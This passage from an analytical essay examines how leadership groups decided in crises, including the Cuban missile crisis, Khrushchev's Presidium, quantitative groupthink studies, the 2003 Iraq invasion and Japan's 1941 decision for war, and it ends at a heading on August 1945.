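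The president wanted to consider the trade as soon as he heard of it. He thought the Jupiters had no military value and that any "rational man" would regard the trade as fair. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, disagreed. At various points Rusk, Robert Kennedy, the head of the CIA and several others did too. They feared that NATO allies would think the United States was sacrificing Turkey to protect itself. Bundy told the president that everyone in the government who dealt with the alliances took this view. When Rusk proposed a reply that put off the question of Turkey, the president noticed that it amounted to a refusal.

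Kennedy repeatedly warned that refusing the trade could lead to 500 bombing sorties in a week and perhaps an invasion, "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". Eight days earlier he had told the Joint Chiefs that attacking Cuba could end with 80 to 100 million casualties. He did not change his mind when he learned that a Soviet missile had shot down a U-2 over Cuba. He agreed to answer Khrushchev's Friday letter first, mostly to placate his advisers, but predicted that Khrushchev would raise the Turkish missiles again.

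That evening Kennedy took eight members of the ExComm into the Oval Office. He said that his brother Robert was about to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, and asked what Robert should say. Rusk, who by then understood how determined Kennedy was, suggested that the United States would not trade publicly, but Robert could tell Dobrynin that the president would remove the Jupiters once the crisis was over. The group quickly agreed and added that the offer would lapse if the Soviets ever mentioned it. Most of the ExComm never heard of the offer. Six months later, the National Security Archive (2023) reports, the Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters, although its leaders did not know why.

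Rusk said in 1987 that he and Kennedy had also prepared a fallback in which the United Nations would propose the trade and Kennedy would accept it. Some historians doubt this. The recordings are firmer evidence, although Kennedy, unlike most of the others, knew he was being recorded and could have been speaking for posterity. But his private offer to Dobrynin matched what he had said all day, and he tried hard to keep that offer out of the record.

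### Khrushchev and his colleagues

The Soviet leadership looked more like a committee than the ExComm did. The Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, could in principle refuse Khrushchev's proposals, and in 1964 it removed him. The 21 May notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 32* (1962) contain his plan to put nuclear missiles in Cuba secretly and announce them afterwards, which he said would be "an offensive policy". The Presidium approved the plan only at a second meeting three days later, which suggests some unease. But General Semyon Ivanov (1962), in *Untitled Notes on the Back of the 24 May 1962 Memorandum*, recorded that every member spoke and that they approved it "entirely and unanimously".

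Khrushchev was no better informed than Kennedy had been in 1961. The head of his missile forces, who knew little about missiles, visited Cuba and told him that palm trees would hide them. Radchenko and Zubok write in *Blundering on the brink* that officers who surveyed the sites in July found the trees 40 to 50 feet apart. The officers told their superiors, but the news apparently never reached Khrushchev. According to the Wilson Center's *Blundering on the Brink*, troops in Cuba also complained that the tropical climate was ruining their equipment, and Moscow did nothing until August.

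Khrushchev's mood changed as soon as the Americans responded. On the night of 22 October, he told the Presidium that he had wanted to frighten the United States, not start a war, and that an attack on Cuba could now grow into one (National Security Archive, *Protocol No. 60*, 2022). He considered letting his troops use tactical nuclear weapons against a landing, but his defence minister urged him to wait because such an order might give the Americans grounds for using theirs. The Soviet leaders turned back the ships that had not yet arrived. According to Fursenko's *Night session of the presidium of the Central Committee, 22-23 October 1962* (2006), Anastas Mikoyan played a critical role that night and had to manoeuvre because the leadership avoided open disagreement.

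So colleagues had some influence, but Khrushchev made the main proposals. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962) records that on 25 October he suggested dismantling the missiles in return for an American promise to leave Cuba alone, and that six others called this "correct and reasonable". The archive's summary of *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) notes that two days later he dictated the added demand about Turkey. On 28 October he agreed to dismantle the missiles. A group that endorses both the deployment and the withdrawal adds little protection, for the same reason that five members with identical judgements are no safer than one.

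Khrushchev's colleagues removed him on 14 October 1964. In *A Hard Day's Night*, Time's reconstruction from the period, Mikhail Suslov accuses him for about four hours and another member attacks his record on agriculture. In December 1964 the CIA could not identify any single account as clearly authentic. Khrushchev's son Sergei recalls in Time's *My Father Nikita Khrushchev's Downfall* that Cuba was among the charges. He says his father replied that the leadership had taken these decisions collectively and that his colleagues had competed to say yes.

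The Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba complicates Weeks's argument that insiders who can remove a leader will restrain him. Khrushchev led a regime of this kind, which she calls a machine, and the insiders did punish him, but only two years later and for many reasons besides Cuba. One of them, Suslov, had attended the May 1962 meeting at which Khrushchev proposed the missiles. Colleagues who approve a gamble share the blame for it, so the leader has less reason to fear that they will punish him for it.

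### Who held back

If the ExComm had decided by majority vote, it would probably have rejected the trade over Turkey on 27 October. A unanimity rule would have blocked both the trade and an air strike, and the blockade would then have continued while Soviet crews finished the missile sites. Kennedy could settle the matter because he did not need his advisers' consent, and he happened to be more cautious than most of them.

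Kennedy's concession may not have been necessary. The notes for 28 October in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) put Khrushchev's agreement to dismantle the missiles in Cuba before the item on Dobrynin's report of his talk with Robert Kennedy. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev gave way before he learned of the secret offer, and the advisers were right that he might settle for Friday's terms. The president did not know this on Saturday night. Giving up missiles he considered useless was a small sacrifice to reduce the risk of nuclear war, so his decision was sound even if it proved unnecessary.

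Other things besides the advisers' new habits probably helped Kennedy make better decisions in 1962 than in 1961. In 1961 he inherited a plan from the CIA, which wanted to carry it out, whereas in 1962 nobody had a finished plan to defend. The possibility of nuclear war also gave everyone a stronger reason to be careful. Finally, Kennedy had learned to distrust confident briefings, which may have improved his decisions whatever procedure his staff followed.

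Kennedy and Khrushchev had both helped create the danger they then retreated from, Kennedy through his covert war on Cuba and Khrushchev by secretly deploying missiles there. They were also lucky, since neither had full control of his forces, which on the Soviet side included the submarine B-59. Still, the week of debate gave Kennedy the option of a blockade and a realistic estimate of what bombing could achieve. But a president who shared Acheson's views could have heard the same debate and ordered the air strike, and none of his advisers would have had the authority to stop him.

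## Scoring American decisions for groupthink

Kennedy's two decisions on Cuba illustrate Janis's theory of groupthink but cannot test it, because Janis chose cases he already regarded as clear successes or failures and then judged how well each group had deliberated. Someone who knows that a landing ended in disaster can easily find earlier moments when advisers kept quiet.

Later researchers tried to judge how decisions were made separately from how they turned out. They read the histories of many decisions and counted procedural faults from a fixed list, while other people rated the outcomes. They could then check whether decisions with more faults had worse outcomes.

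### Seven faults in nineteen crises

Janis took part in an early test of this kind. Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, examined how presidents handled 19 crises between 1945 and 1975. They looked for seven faults that Janis and the psychologist Leon Mann had described ten years earlier. A group commits one of these faults if it

- overlooks important objectives
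- considers too few options
- fails to examine the risks of the option it prefers
- makes little effort to find information
- favours information that suits it
- never returns to options it rejected early on
- makes no detailed plans for carrying out the decision or for what to do if it fails.

Outside experts rated each crisis's effect on America's vital interests and on the level of international conflict. Crises with many faults in the decision-making tended to turn out worse on both counts.

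Even with outside experts, hindsight can still affect the fault counts, because the people counting the faults know how each crisis ended. Suppose that faults have no effect on outcomes, that half the crises went badly, and that an unbiased reader would find three or four faults in a typical crisis, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If hindsight leads readers to find one extra fault in every failure and miss one in every success, faults and bad outcomes will correlate at about 0.55. With 19 cases, a correlation above about 0.46 is statistically significant. A fairly small bias could therefore produce a significant correlation even if faults had no effect, and Baron and Hershey's experiments on outcome bias suggest that some bias is likely.

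Incomplete historical sources can also mislead readers. Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, argued that the 1987 study had relied on such sources for the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of its cases. New evidence was emerging, including transcripts of ExComm meetings that Welch and Blight introduced in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*. Welch also questioned the study's criteria and conclusions. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) rejected his reassessment in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a reply in the same issue of the journal.

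Correcting one crisis out of 19 would not change the result much. If the missile crisis were 1.5 standard deviations better than average on both procedure and outcome, it would contribute about 0.12 to the correlation, and lowering its procedure score to the average would remove that contribution. Welch's criticism is more troubling for the other 18 crises, because if the sources were misleading about the best documented case, they may well be misleading about the rest, where fewer records exist to expose the mistake. For example, most members of the ExComm never heard of Kennedy's secret offer on the Turkish missiles, so anyone scoring the full group's debate would be scoring people who mostly did not know about it.

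### Which groups follow bad procedures

Schafer and Crichlow (1996), in *Antecedents of groupthink*, re-examined the 19 crises to find out why some groups made more of these errors than others. Faulty procedure correlated with five conditions: no tradition of impartial leadership, no tradition of methodical work, the group's overestimation of itself, closed-mindedness, and pressure among members to agree. It did not correlate with two conditions that Janis had expected to matter, similarity among the group's members and a recent failure.

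The findings about leadership and method are the most useful, because an observer can look for these traditions before a crisis. The other three conditions are close to being faults. A closed-minded group will almost by definition favour information that suits it, so a correlation between the two is little evidence that one causes the other. The negative findings are also weak, because with only 19 cases a real correlation of 0.4 would fail to reach significance about six times in ten.

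*The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) examined 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and had 21 experts rate the outcomes. Stress, shortage of time and other features of the situation made very little difference to the outcomes or to how well groups handled information. The structure of the group and its handling of information were both related to the outcomes. These findings make it less likely that hard crises explain the whole pattern by causing both hurried meetings and bad results, although 31 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

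The largest of these studies, Schafer and Crichlow's *Groupthink Versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations* (2010), covers 39 cases from nine administrations. The researchers chose major decisions without first considering whether the process or the result had been good. Experts who did not know the hypotheses rated the outcomes, and the researchers scored the procedures using definitions they had written in advance. For example, they recorded "poor information search" if a group failed to pursue information that it needed to judge its options and that might have been available, whether because of arrogance, ignorance or misplaced deference.

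In a review of the book, the former American diplomat Barry Fulton counts 37 variables: 11 for the situation, 11 for the group's structure, eight for its procedures and seven for the leader's psychology. Only one situational variable was statistically significant. Better structures and procedures were associated with better results for national interests and less international conflict. Fulton thinks that, among the leaders' traits, distrust of others' motives did the most consistent harm.

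With so many variables and so few cases, some of the individual results are probably due to chance. Even if none of the 37 variables mattered, testing each against both outcomes would produce about four results significant at the usual 5% level. Fulton also notes that Schafer and Crichlow studied only one side of each dispute, a weakness they acknowledge. A careful government can do badly because its opponent was careful too.

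### Iraq in 2003

In March 2003 the United States invaded Iraq, largely because President George W. Bush and his advisers believed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. The invaders found no stockpiles, and the occupation faced a long insurgency. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee called the decision a case of groupthink (Los Angeles Times, 2004). Schafer and Crichlow devoted a chapter to it and called the decision-making group "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away".

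The table uses the seven faults from the 1987 study to show how scoring works in practice. Its evidence comes from two political scientists. Pfiffner examined the use of intelligence before the war, and Saunders (2017), in *No Substitute for Experience*, examined the planning for its aftermath.

| Fault | Evidence from the Iraq decision |
|---|---|
| Overlooks objectives | Bush opposed nation-building, then came to want a democratic Iraq without committing the means to build one |
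| Considers too few options | The debate narrowed to invading with a small force or not invading |
| Fails to examine risks | General Tommy Franks told Bush that "lord mayors" would run the main towns, and there was little follow-up |
| Makes little effort to find information | Planners concentrated on toppling Saddam and did not test optimistic assumptions about the aftermath |
| Favours information that suits it | Officials accepted intelligence that fitted their policy, and pressed or bypassed the agencies when it did not |
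| Never returns to rejected options | As Bush's aims for Iraq grew, the administration kept the small-force plan |
| Makes no detailed or fallback plans | Nobody guarded against the main risks of the occupation, though some humanitarian planning succeeded |

On this reading the decision scores seven out of seven, though a stricter reader might leave out the last fault because of the humanitarian planning. Yes-or-no scoring treats a small lapse in planning the same as having no plan. Hindsight is also hard to avoid. Saunders relies heavily on journalists' reconstructions, and a National Defense University study of the Afghanistan and Iraq wars (NDU Press, 2015) drew mainly on 23 senior leaders' accounts of their decisions. People giving such accounts after a war has gone badly have reputations to protect.

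A high score does not mean that the group suffered from groupthink in Janis's sense. Saunders points out that Janis stressed cohesion, whereas George W. Bush's administration was full of tension. By her account, the group that managed the much more successful Gulf War of 1991 was close and friendly. Schafer and Crichlow avoid this difficulty by treating groupthink as only one kind of bad procedure. They also dispute Janis's advice to make groups less cohesive, and recommend a balance between cohesion and dissent.

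Landau-Wells, Casler and colleagues (2024) discuss another explanation, from a book by the political scientist George Edwards, who blames policy disasters on premises that leaders never examined when they defined the problem. If everyone in the room assumes that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction, they can debate the invasion plan thoroughly and still go to war by mistake. A scorer would catch this error only by counting the unexamined premise as a fault, which is much easier once everyone knows it was false.

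### Groups that cannot agree

The political scientists Alex Mintz and Carly Wayne have studied the opposite failure to groupthink, which they call polythink. Members of the group see the problem so differently that they misunderstand one another, leak to the press, and either fail to decide or settle for whatever nobody strongly opposes. The handbook chapter *Group Decision Making in Conflict* describes a shift from groupthink to polythink in the Iraq war.

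Some of the trouble was visible early on. Bush left his advisers' disputes unsettled and sent Paul Bremer to run the occupation with ambiguous instructions. Bush had the authority to end the disputes, but nobody has that authority in a committee where every member can block a decision. Polythink should therefore be more dangerous in such a committee, especially once a war has begun.

Two of Janis's remedies, devil's advocates and outside critics, could make this condition worse, because a group that already disagrees about everything needs a way to decide more than it needs another dissenter.

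### The same advisers under two Bushes

Several of George W. Bush's advisers on Iraq had advised his father, George H. W. Bush, during the Gulf War. Dick Cheney was defence secretary in 1991 and vice president in 2003. Colin Powell was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff during the first war and secretary of state before the second. The elder Bush had been ambassador to the United Nations, envoy to China, head of the CIA and vice president, whereas his son had almost no experience of foreign policy. Saunders compares the two wars and concludes that experienced advisers cannot make up for an inexperienced president.

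A president who knows the subject can see what is missing from a plan, and advisers who expect hard questions check their own work first. A novice president cannot spot those gaps even after a full briefing. His advisers then work with little oversight, which can make them overconfident and lead them to collect information only on the parts of the problem that interest them. He also has a political reason to sideline a dissenter who is more respected than he is. Powell, for example, dominated the press conference at which Bush announced his appointment, and soon lost influence.

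In October 1990 George H. W. Bush asked for a briefing on attacking the Iraqi forces occupying Kuwait. Cheney and Powell first went through the plan in detail at the Pentagon. Cheney concluded that attacking with the forces then in place would be extremely risky, and he wanted the president to understand why. Bush heard the plan the next day, asked many questions and decided that the military was not ready. Powell later suggested that Cheney's ideas had changed little by 2003, but that in 1991 Cheney had worked for a self-assured president and with colleagues who could contain him.

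The comparison is unusually close, but experience was not the only difference between the two cases. The younger Bush decided after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which made inaction look more dangerous. His father wanted only to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, a much easier goal to plan for than replacing a government. Saunders adds that by 2007, when the younger Bush decided to send more troops to Iraq, he was questioning his advisers closely and overruling some of them. He had more experience by then, but he had also watched the first plan fail, and either could explain the change.

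### Who spoke in 2,685 meetings

To count faults, a reader has to judge how well people deliberated. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, avoided that judgement by measuring the advisers. They collected records of 2,685 meetings between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, including 791 formal sessions of the National Security Council. They divided the records into 104,504 contributions by 1,134 people.

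To estimate how hawkish each person was, the researchers used surveys that had asked members of the American foreign policy elite about issues such as using force to contain communism. They trained a statistical model to predict the answers from biographical facts, including party, education, birth decade and military service, and applied it to the people in the meetings. They also adjusted for changes in the two parties' views. The estimates are rough, but they don't depend on what anyone said or decided in the meetings, so knowing how a crisis ended cannot distort them.

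The meetings were more than a formality. In a sample of 258 of them, presidents asked for information or advice in about a third of their contributions, and 64% of the meetings included some debate. In another sample, advisers at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72% more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th.

Presidents made 950 decisions about adversaries in these meetings, 702 of them conflictual and 248 cooperative. Meetings in which hawks did more of the talking produced more conflictual decisions, even after controlling for the president's own hawkishness, the agenda and the number of people from each main department. The predicted number of conflictual decisions per meeting rose from 0.14 with the least hawkish set of advisers to 0.42 with the most hawkish.

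Most changes in a group are smaller than that. On the researchers' scale from 0 to 1, Vice President Richard Nixon scored 0.42 in 1954 and Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, scored 0.72. If they were the only advisers at a meeting and spoke equally often, the group would score 0.57. If Radford spoke three times as often as Nixon, it would score 0.64, and the model would predict about 26% more conflictual decisions.

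A president who had already decided to use force might invite hawks to a meeting just to announce the decision. To check for this, the researchers set the meetings aside and looked at how hawkish the senior officials in office were each month. The United States became involved in more militarized disputes when those officials were more hawkish. Presidents also choose their officials, but hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them, so presidents were evidently not just appointing people like themselves. The president's own hawkishness had no clear effect, though an effect could easily have gone undetected with only eight presidents in the study.

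Jost and colleagues also tested whether hawkish advisers had more influence over less experienced presidents, and found no significant difference. This does not directly contradict Saunders, because she writes about how well a government examines the risks of its policy, while Jost and colleagues measured how conflictual the policy was. Hawks might get their way equally often under both kinds of president, but an experienced president might make them prepare more thoroughly.

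Conflictual decisions, which range from threats to the use of force, are not necessarily errors, and some may have prevented something worse. The study therefore supports the limited but important conclusion that advisers who cannot block a president still influence what he does. Whether consulting them makes a disaster less likely depends partly on who they are.

### Comparing groups with lone leaders

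All these researchers compared groups with other groups, so their studies don't show whether a leader who consults nobody fails more or less often than a group. Suppose that groups with good procedures fail in 30% of crises and groups with bad procedures in 60%. A leader deciding alone could fail in 45% of crises, less often than the groups with bad procedures, or in 75%, more often than either kind of group, and the studies would be consistent with both rates.

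The meeting records offer some evidence about group size, since they range from a president with one adviser to sessions with dozens of officials. With the number of people from the main departments held constant, each extra person was associated with a slightly higher balance of conflictual over cooperative decisions, by about 0.02 to 0.03 per meeting. This is weak evidence that larger meetings do harm, because presidents may have called more people together when they were considering forceful action. But it gives no support to the idea that larger meetings restrain a president.

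The evidence also comes mostly from the United States. The 19 crises and the 2,685 meetings are all American, and Fulton reports that six of the nine leaders in Schafer and Crichlow's book were American presidents. A president can overrule all of his advisers, so the American cases provide no direct evidence about groups whose members hold vetoes. Jost's data on 152 countries suggest that the quality of advice matters elsewhere too, but he and his colleagues expect advisers' own views to matter less in personalist regimes, where a ruler can punish anyone who disagrees.

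Researchers could score a lone ruler on most of the seven faults, since one person can also consider too few options or neglect to plan for failure. They would need good records of what he knew and considered. For the American meetings, assistants photographed over half a million pages in presidential libraries and other archives, but a ruler who decides alone may leave no minutes.

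## Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan's decision to go to war with the United States in 1941 is the strongest case against committees, because no dictator ordered the attack. Several well-informed men had the power to stop it, and some of them expected Japan to lose. The leaders left unusually full records, and Ike's *Japan's Decision for War* translates those of 62 conferences held from March to December 1941.

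### Who had to agree

Under the Meiji constitution, the cabinet advised the emperor on government, while the army and navy general staffs advised him separately on military operations. The prime minister could not give orders to the staffs. He also could not command his own ministers, who were legally his equals, as Shigeru Ishiba explained in *Reflection by Prime Minister* (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, 2025), a statement on why the political system failed to prevent the war.

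Moriyama writes in *Japan's Southward Advance and Intelligence in 1941* that one dissenting minister could stop the cabinet from deciding, and that a cabinet that could not decide had to resign. The army or navy could also bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In July 1940 the war minister resigned from the government of Mitsumasa Yonai, an admiral whom the army disliked. The army refused to name a successor, and the government fell because no cabinet could function without a war minister.

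The main ministers and the chiefs of staff met in liaison conferences to reach agreement, often several times a month. Important decisions then went to an imperial conference, where the same men presented them to Emperor Hirohito. An account by JACAR, a Japanese historical archive, shows that this second stage added little. A liaison conference drafted a new national policy on 28 June 1941, and an imperial conference adopted it on 2 July. There, the president of the Privy Council asked questions, and men who had attended the liaison conference answered them.

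The emperor usually kept his opinions to himself. Prince Fumimaro Konoye (also spelled Konoe), prime minister until October, complained in *Memoirs of Prince Konoye* (1946) that only the emperor could restrain both the cabinet and the general staffs. Unlike an American president, who could settle a quarrel between his army and navy, the emperor had "the form but not the substance of power" (U.S. Naval Institute, 1959).

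In Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), an interview about her book on the decision, the historian Eri Hotta argues that civilians shared the blame for the war, which many people afterward placed on the military alone. She points out that civilians and officers met more than 70 times in the year before the war, and that the civilians had an equal say. Konoye, however, wrote that the cabinet did not know what preparations the military was making. Both can be right, since a minister may be able to refuse a policy but not control how the army carries it out.

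### The July compromise and the oil embargo

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, while Japan was in the fourth year of a war in China that it could not finish. The foreign minister, Yosuke Matsuoka, wanted Japan to attack the Soviet Union too. Some army officers agreed, but the navy opposed a northern war and most leaders preferred to expand southwards. The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted an agreement with the United States.

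The policy of 2 July gave something to almost everyone. Japan would continue its war in China, keep negotiating with Washington, advance into southern French Indochina and prepare to attack the Soviet Union if circumstances became favourable. The text included a statement that Japan would not shrink from war with Britain and the United States, which Moriyama considers a bluff to win over Matsuoka. Konoye described the occupation of Indochina as "a sort of consolation prize" for those who had demanded immediate war with the Soviets.

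The army and navy had concluded that the Western powers would avoid a decisive confrontation if Japan left British and Dutch territory alone. Kijuro Shidehara, a former foreign minister without access to secret intelligence, warned Konoye that moving into southern Indochina could lead to war. Japanese troops entered the region in late July. The United States then froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off its oil because Japan could not pay for it.

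Konoye then tried to bypass his own system. He proposed a meeting with President Franklin Roosevelt, at which he would agree terms and ask the emperor to issue an edict silencing the opposition at home. But American codebreakers had just deciphered a version of the July policy. According to Moriyama, the US secretary of war, Henry Stimson, took it as proof that Konoye's proposal was a trick. The policy was vague enough for every faction in Tokyo to accept, but that vagueness looked like double-dealing to Washington. Roosevelt eventually insisted that Japan accept certain principles before any meeting.

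### What they knew about their chances

Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that Japan had enough oil to keep the fleet at war for eighteen months. Morton's *Japan's Decision for War* recounts that he doubted Japan could win a sweeping victory in that time and advised an agreement with the United States. Teiichi Suzuki, who ran the government's Planning Board, expected the blockade to cause Japan's collapse within two years. He urged the leaders to decide quickly between war and peace.

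In the summer of 1941, the government's Total War Research Institute forecast that Japan would be defeated. Ishiba cites this forecast and a similar one from the Akimaru Agency, a research group set up by the army ministry. Friar Musings' *Momentum to War* (2026), a blog history, dates the institute's conclusion to late August and adds that army intelligence had made similar estimates. In Morton's account, however, the institute's studies called for seizing the Dutch East Indies in November and attacking British and American possessions a month later. The two descriptions are compatible, because a plan for the first six months of a war does little to predict who will win it.

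American industry was about ten times the size of Japan's. Morton says Japan's leaders fully appreciated its potential and America's ability to fight on two fronts. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that victory would require Japan to march into Washington and dictate peace in the White House. Hotta says that even Nagano objected to Yamamoto's plan, arguing that Japan was not going to win anyway.

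Their estimates also showed that conquest would bring little oil at first, because the enemy would probably destroy the wells in the Dutch East Indies and Japan would have to ship home whatever it could extract. Konoye reports the Planning Board's figures from the autumn.

| Source of oil | Expected output |
|---|---|
| Conquest of the Dutch East Indies | At most 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second; about 5 million only after five or six years |
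| Synthetic oil, after spending two billion yen | 530,000 tons by the end of 1943 and 4 million by the end of 1944 |

Konoye thought the figures clearly favoured synthetic oil over conquest. That was true only if Japan could wait, since conquest promised up to 1.8 million tons in the first two years. The forecast for synthetic oil may also have been optimistic. Still, given the figures, the leaders had reason to ask how much oil Japan would need if it did not go to war, since a fleet in port burns far less.

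### A deadline that each side read differently

By early September the chiefs of staff wanted to fight before Japan's oil ran low, and Konoye wanted to keep negotiating. They compromised by agreeing to prepare for war while negotiating for about a month. The University of Virginia's translation, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*, says that if diplomacy had no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war".

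Morton notes that General Hideki Tojo, the war minister, took the Japanese phrase as a decision for war, but Konoye did not. Konoye argued that resolving to open hostilities was different from opening them, and that Japan could therefore still live with the embargo if the talks failed. Because the phrase was ambiguous, both men could accept the text, and Konoye could put off a confrontation with Tojo. He was more likely to lose that confrontation later, when the army could cite an imperial decision.

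The emperor was uneasy. On 5 September he asked General Hajime Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, how long a war with the United States would last. Sugiyama expected operations in the South Pacific to take about three months. The emperor reminded him that in 1937 he had promised to finish the war in China in one month. When Sugiyama blamed the size of China's interior, the emperor replied that the Pacific was boundless. Nagano supported Sugiyama by comparing Japan to a patient who would decline without a dangerous operation.

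At the next day's conference the emperor read out a poem about peace by his grandfather. The chiefs assured him that they would put diplomacy first, but the deadline remained.

Konoye had accepted the deadline set in September to gain time, but it proved hard to move because the emperor had sanctioned it. In October Tojo argued that abandoning the September decision would mean that the prime minister, the service ministers and the chiefs of staff had all failed in their duty as advisers to the throne, and that they would all have to resign.

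### Why the navy would not say no

On 12 October Konoye invited the army, navy and foreign ministers and Suzuki to his house. He proposed that Japan agree in principle to withdraw its troops from China, as the Americans demanded, and then negotiate with China to station some there. Tojo refused, calling the stationing of troops "the life of the Army".

Before the meeting, a naval official told the cabinet secretary that the navy wanted to avoid war but could not say so openly. The official said that the navy minister, Koshiro Oikawa, would leave the decision to the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye. Oikawa did so, and Konoye chose to continue negotiating. But according to *War Minister Togo's Testimony* (the title misspells his name), the war minister, Hideki Tojo, objected that the prime minister could not decide on war or peace alone.

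Two days later the head of the army's Military Affairs Bureau asked the navy for help. He said the army could control its own officers if the navy would openly say that it did not want war. His naval counterpart answered that the navy could not say this formally. That night Tojo sent Konoye a message that he too would have to reconsider if the navy minister spoke clearly. The cabinet resigned on 16 October.

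The navy's rivalry with the army helps explain its silence. Hotta says the two services constantly fought over budgets. An admiral who admitted the fleet could not fight the United States would have given the army a good argument for taking the navy's share of money and materials. Each service was also managing aggressive mid-ranking officers. Ishiba notes that ultranationalists and young officers had killed three sitting prime ministers in the preceding decades, and in August 1941 an attacker tried to kill another minister, Kiichiro Hiranuma.

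Tojo's offer to reconsider may not have been sincere, since it put the blame for retreat on the navy. But if Oikawa, the navy minister, had cared only about avoiding war, he would have had little to lose by testing the offer. If he had refused to support war, he would have blocked the decision, at least for a time, because Japan could not cross the Pacific without a fleet.

### From a new cabinet to a unanimous vote

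Tojo became prime minister on 18 October with instructions from the emperor to reconsider policy without regard to the September decision. Hotta says Tojo did try at first to avert war. His cabinet and the chiefs of staff met almost continuously, but on 5 November they reached much the same decision as before, with a new deadline of 25 November, later moved to the 29th. They also approved two more offers to the United States.

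Japan had military reasons to hurry. By March 1942, American reinforcements would make the plan extremely risky. Japan also wanted to finish conquering Malaya by spring, when the Soviet Union could most easily attack Manchuria. Meanwhile, every week of talks used up oil. Waiting had been the safe choice in the spring of 1941, but because of the embargo it now seemed to lead to defeat without a battle.

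On 26 November the Americans rejected Japan's last offer, and the fleet sailed for Hawaii under orders to turn back if the diplomats succeeded. At the end of the month the former prime ministers gave their views. Yonai warned against ruining the country to avoid a slow decline. Konoye asked why Japan could not stay at peace and do without American trade. Tojo replied that the result would be "gradual impoverishment". On 1 December the imperial conference voted unanimously for war.

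The emperor said nothing, and later explained that he had feared a veto would provoke a coup like the one officers had attempted in 1936. In The Christian Science Monitor's *New memo reveals Japanese leaders' thoughts on eve of Pearl Harbor*, the historian Furukawa describes Tojo as a bureaucrat who reported everything to the emperor and went ahead unless the emperor objected. Each man could therefore treat the other as responsible for the decision.

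### How narrow interests add up to a wide war

The political scientist Jack Snyder offers a general explanation for such decisions in *Myths of Empire* (1991), which compares Japan with Germany, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States. Wikisum's *Snyder*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, identifies two causes of overexpansion. Groups support each other's programmes, which is called logrolling, and they justify the result with strategic "myths". Groups with a narrow interest in expansion gain from their own programme, while the whole country shares the burden.

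Suppose that the army and the navy each want a programme worth 10 points to themselves. Each programme also imposes a loss of 12 points, split equally among the army, the navy and the rest of the country. Each service would lose 4 points if only the other's programme went ahead, so it would veto that programme. If they approve both, each service gains 10 points and loses 8, for a net gain of 2. The rest of the country loses 8 points, and the country as a whole, services included, loses 4. Both services prefer this bargain to the status quo, which is all that veto-player theory requires for policy to change, so their vetoes don't prevent it.

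The July policy and the war plan both fit this account well. In August the army wanted to take Malaya first and bypass the American-controlled Philippines, to delay American entry into the war. The navy wanted to start with the Philippines, because American forces there could attack its supply lines. They agreed to attack both at once. Morton says that planners recognised that this dispersed their forces dangerously, but adopted it because it was the only plan that reconciled the two services.

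The compromise also removed any chance that the United States would stay out of the war. In a February 1941 Gallup poll, only 39% of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan from taking Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Morton thinks attacking the United States at all was perhaps Japan's major error.

One of the myths Snyder describes is the domino theory, the belief that one loss will lead to others. Tojo used it on 12 October when he argued that withdrawing from China under American pressure would weaken Japan's hold on Manchuria and Korea.

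Snyder's theory explains less well why nobody undid the bargain in the autumn. By then the navy's leaders doubted that the southern war was worth fighting, so what they gained from the bargain no longer fully explains why they kept to it. They had made a claim about what their service could do and could not withdraw it without humiliation. Hotta also stresses that each service had its own factions, so treating the army and the navy as two bargainers leaves out some of the pressure on their leaders.

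### A calculated gamble?

Some historians think Japan's leaders understood the risk they were taking. Morton argues that Japan planned a limited war. It would seize the southern oilfields, cripple the American fleet and fortify a defensive line over the next eighteen months to two years. With Germany dominating Europe, the United States might then prefer a settlement to a long war. Japan had won a similarly limited war against Russia in 1905, when Theodore Roosevelt helped arrange the peace. But Konoye reminded Tojo that no third country would be ready to mediate this time.

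Whether the gamble was reasonable depends mostly on how bad it would have been to accept American terms. Suppose that defeat scores −100 for Japan, a favourable settlement +20, and accepting the terms −30. War is then the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds about 58%. If accepting the terms scores −90 instead, a chance of just over 8% is enough. Tojo and Nagano reasoned as though submission would be nearly as bad as defeat, which is the loss framing that leads people to gamble in experiments.

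That judgement was the weakest part of their case. The Americans were demanding that Japan leave China, which would have humiliated the army but left Japan independent and able to buy oil again. Suzuki told Konoye that higher domestic production could prevent the gradual impoverishment that Tojo considered inevitable, then added that going to war was a matter of domestic politics. Okazaki and Okubo find that Japan's war economy adapted well enough to sustain more than three and a half years of fighting. This suggests that collapse within two years was not certain, although it doesn't prove that Japan could have endured an embargo in peacetime, since it had conquered new resources by then.

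American leaders made mistakes too. Jeffrey Record, who taught strategy at the US Air War College, thinks deterrence failed on both sides. A meeting with Roosevelt might also have given Konoye the support he needed. But Japan's leaders had forecasts of defeat, doubted their own plan and knew of an alternative, so their decision meets the definition of a catastrophic military error.

A single leader might have done better or worse. Konoye would have continued the talks in October if the choice had been his alone, though he had led Japan into the war in China and approved the move into Indochina. Tojo would probably have gone to war if he had held sole power.

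### The deadlock of August 1945

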